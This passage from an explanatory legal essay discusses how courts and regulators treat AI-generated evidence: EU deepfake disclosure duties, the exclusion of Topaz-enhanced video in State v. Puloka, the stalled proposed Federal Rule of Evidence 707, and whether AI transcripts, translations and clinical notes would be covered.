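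Article 50(4) adds duties for deployers, the organisations and professionals who use an AI system. They must disclose deepfakes (realistic but false images, audio or video) and AI-generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. A newspaper that published an unreviewed machine translation of a foreign minister's statement might therefore have a disclosure duty that the translation software's provider does not have.

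These duties would probably not have applied to most of the people who spread the false pictures after the three American shootings, even if the shootings had happened in the EU. Someone who uses an AI tool for personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer. Nor is an office that only passes on a picture someone else made, as the sheriff's office in Utah apparently did.

### State v. Puloka

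American courts have dealt with conversion tools mainly when deciding whether a jury may see their output as evidence. The best-known ruling is *State v. Puloka*, from a trial court in King County, Washington, in March 2024. The state charged Joshua Puloka with three counts of murder for killing three people during a fight at a bar in 2021. According to Quimbee's *State v. Puloka*, a summary for law students, he said that he had tried to calm the situation, then fired in self-defence and hit two bystanders unintentionally.

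A bystander's iPhone captured about ten seconds of the shooting. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* reports that the original video was already in evidence, but the defence also wanted to show an enhanced version. Its expert argued that the original had low resolution and a lot of motion blur. Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels* names the software as Topaz Video AI and Adobe Premiere Pro. Topaz Video AI estimates the detail it adds, as other AI upscalers do.

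The expert evidence against the enhanced version came from Fredericks, a forensic video analyst. Casebriefsco's *State v. Puloka* reports that Fredericks relied on guidance from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence, a body that develops standards for forensic work. For small objects, the guidance prefers a method called nearest neighbour, which enlarges an image by repeating its existing pixels. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have brightness values of 2 and 8, and the software has to turn them into four:

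| Method | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 2, 2, 8, 8 |
| Blending | 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| Generative upscaling | 2, 9, 1, 8 |

Nearest neighbour makes the picture blocky but adds no brightness values that weren't in the original. Blending adds intermediate values using a fixed formula that anyone can check. In this invented example, the generative upscaler added a stripe because its training images often had one. In the actual case, according to Casebriefsco, neither the defence expert nor other forensic analysts nor the court could evaluate how Topaz arrived at its results.

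Washington courts apply the Frye test, which requires a new scientific method to be generally accepted by the relevant scientific community. The defence could point to film-makers' wide use of Topaz as acceptance. According to Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?*, Judge Leroy McCullough held that the relevant community was forensic video analysts, who had not accepted the software, and he excluded the enhanced video. He also found that showing it would confuse the issues and muddle the eyewitness testimony. SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024) quotes his concern that arguing over the model's process, which other experts could not review, might become a "trial within a trial".

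The choice of community largely decided the matter, and it was the right choice. Film-makers want pictures that look good, and research on upscaling shows that a more realistic picture can be less accurate. The jury also lost little by the exclusion, because it could still watch the original. The decision would be harder if an enhancement seemed to support a defendant's account and the jury could make out nothing in the original. *Puloka* is a trial court ruling and does not bind other courts.

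The European Commission might well class the same processing as sharpening for clarity, which needs no mark. The two positions are compatible, since an unmarked video can still be poor evidence, so a lawyer could not cite the European exemption to argue that the enhancement is reliable.

### Proposed Rule 707

The defence in *Puloka* presented its video through an expert, whom the other side could question. Software evidence can also reach an American federal court without an expert. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert testimony to have a sufficient basis in facts and to apply reliable methods reliably, and these requirements extend to any software the expert relies on. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, explains that Rule 702 does not clearly apply when a witness "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program without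 knowing how it works. The committee proposed Rule 707 to cover such cases.

The version published for comment in August 2025 covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert. The evidence would have to meet the standards of Rule 702 if that rule would apply to the same evidence from a human witness. The version exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments." *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an article in the Texas Law Review, gives electric scales and blood pressure machines as examples of devices outside the rule.

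Both the coverage and the exemption drew objections. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group, pointed out that "machine-generated", read literally, includes a computer printout. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules records that critics also found the exemption for simple instruments vague. A thermometer is simple in the sense that a witness can explain in a sentence how it responds to temperature. Familiarity is a poor test of simplicity, because a phone's dictation button is as familiar as a thermometer but depends on a great deal of software and data.

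Other critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who advised the committee, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Of the 59 written comments received by the deadline, 3 supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

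On 7 May 2026 the committee considered a redraft that removed the exemption for simple instruments and replaced "machine-generated" with "a product of artificial intelligence". The chair, Judge Jesse Furman, said the new term would make clear that the rule did not cover faxes, emails or data extracted from phones. Under the redraft, a party would have to notify the other side and would normally have to provide an expert to show that the system was reliable. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Facts that a court can accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them, such as a distance on Google Maps, would be exempt.

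The committee members preferred this version to two stricter ones but did not send it for public comment. They first wanted to hear from technical experts and practising lawyers, partly about how to define AI. The Justice Department opposed any rule, arguing that the problem had not yet appeared in court and that judges could already demand an expert. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, answered that such evidence was already appearing in cases. Owens distinguished software that copies a phone's contents, which may need no expert, from an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns or relationships.

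Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. The committee planned to hold the discussion with outside experts at its next meeting, on 15 October in Boston, according to PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*. Before the meeting, the Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* asked the committee to examine how a party could challenge AI evidence at trial with no expert to cross-examine. The prospects for a rule look poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

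### Whether a transcript or translation would be covered

The redraft would apply to a transcript or translation only if the software counts as AI, no expert presents the output, and a human witness who presented the same content would have to satisfy Rule 702. Its definition of AI includes systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A generative transcriber predicts each word, so it probably qualifies, though a supplier could dispute whether a transcript influences an environment. The comparison with a human witness then decides most cases:

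| Output offered without an expert | Person who could do the same work | Covered by the redraft? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript of clear speech in English | Anyone who can hear and type | Probably not |
| Transcript of a muffled recording | A trained analyst, or someone who knows the voice | Arguable |
| Translation of a foreign-language message | A qualified translator | Probably |
| AI-enhanced video frame | A forensic video analyst | Probably |

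The comparison works well for translation, because translating into English takes specialised knowledge. It works less well for transcription, because writing down clear speech takes no expertise. The rule would therefore treat the software's transcript as ordinary evidence, even though the software might invent content that a person would not, such as a recipe added to a remark about peanut butter. The rule would depend on how hard the task is for a human, which is a poor guide to where a generative model invents content.

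Roth's suggestion that the rule should cover "computer-generated conclusions" would not obviously help. Every word in a transcript is a conclusion that the software generated from the sound and its language prior, but the transcript looks like a record of what somebody said, and a lawyer would probably present it as one. A judge who did not know that the software had inferred the words could easily group a transcription program with software that copies a phone.

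Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes instead using the rule against hearsay, which generally prevents witnesses from repeating what another person told them. According to the abstract of his article, reproduced in Solum (2026), *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, he would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI and use the existing exceptions to decide which to admit. The committee considers hearsay rules a poor fit because their remedy is cross-examination, which is impossible with software. Translation would raise a further difficulty under Bellin's approach, because American courts often treat a human interpreter as a conduit for the speaker and don't count the translation as a separate statement. If they extended this treatment to software, they would be assuming that it translated faithfully.

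An AI-written clinical note might avoid all these rules. Once a doctor has signed it, a hospital would normally offer it in evidence as the doctor's own record. The note might contain no sign that software wrote it, so the other side would have to know to ask.

For recordings, an older federal rule gives some protection. A party that wants to prove what a recording contains normally has to produce the recording itself, so the jury can compare it with the transcript. But the rule makes an exception if the original no longer exists and the party did not destroy it in bad faith. A company that routinely deletes its audio for privacy reasons could probably rely on that exception, and the transcript might then be the only evidence of what the recording contained.
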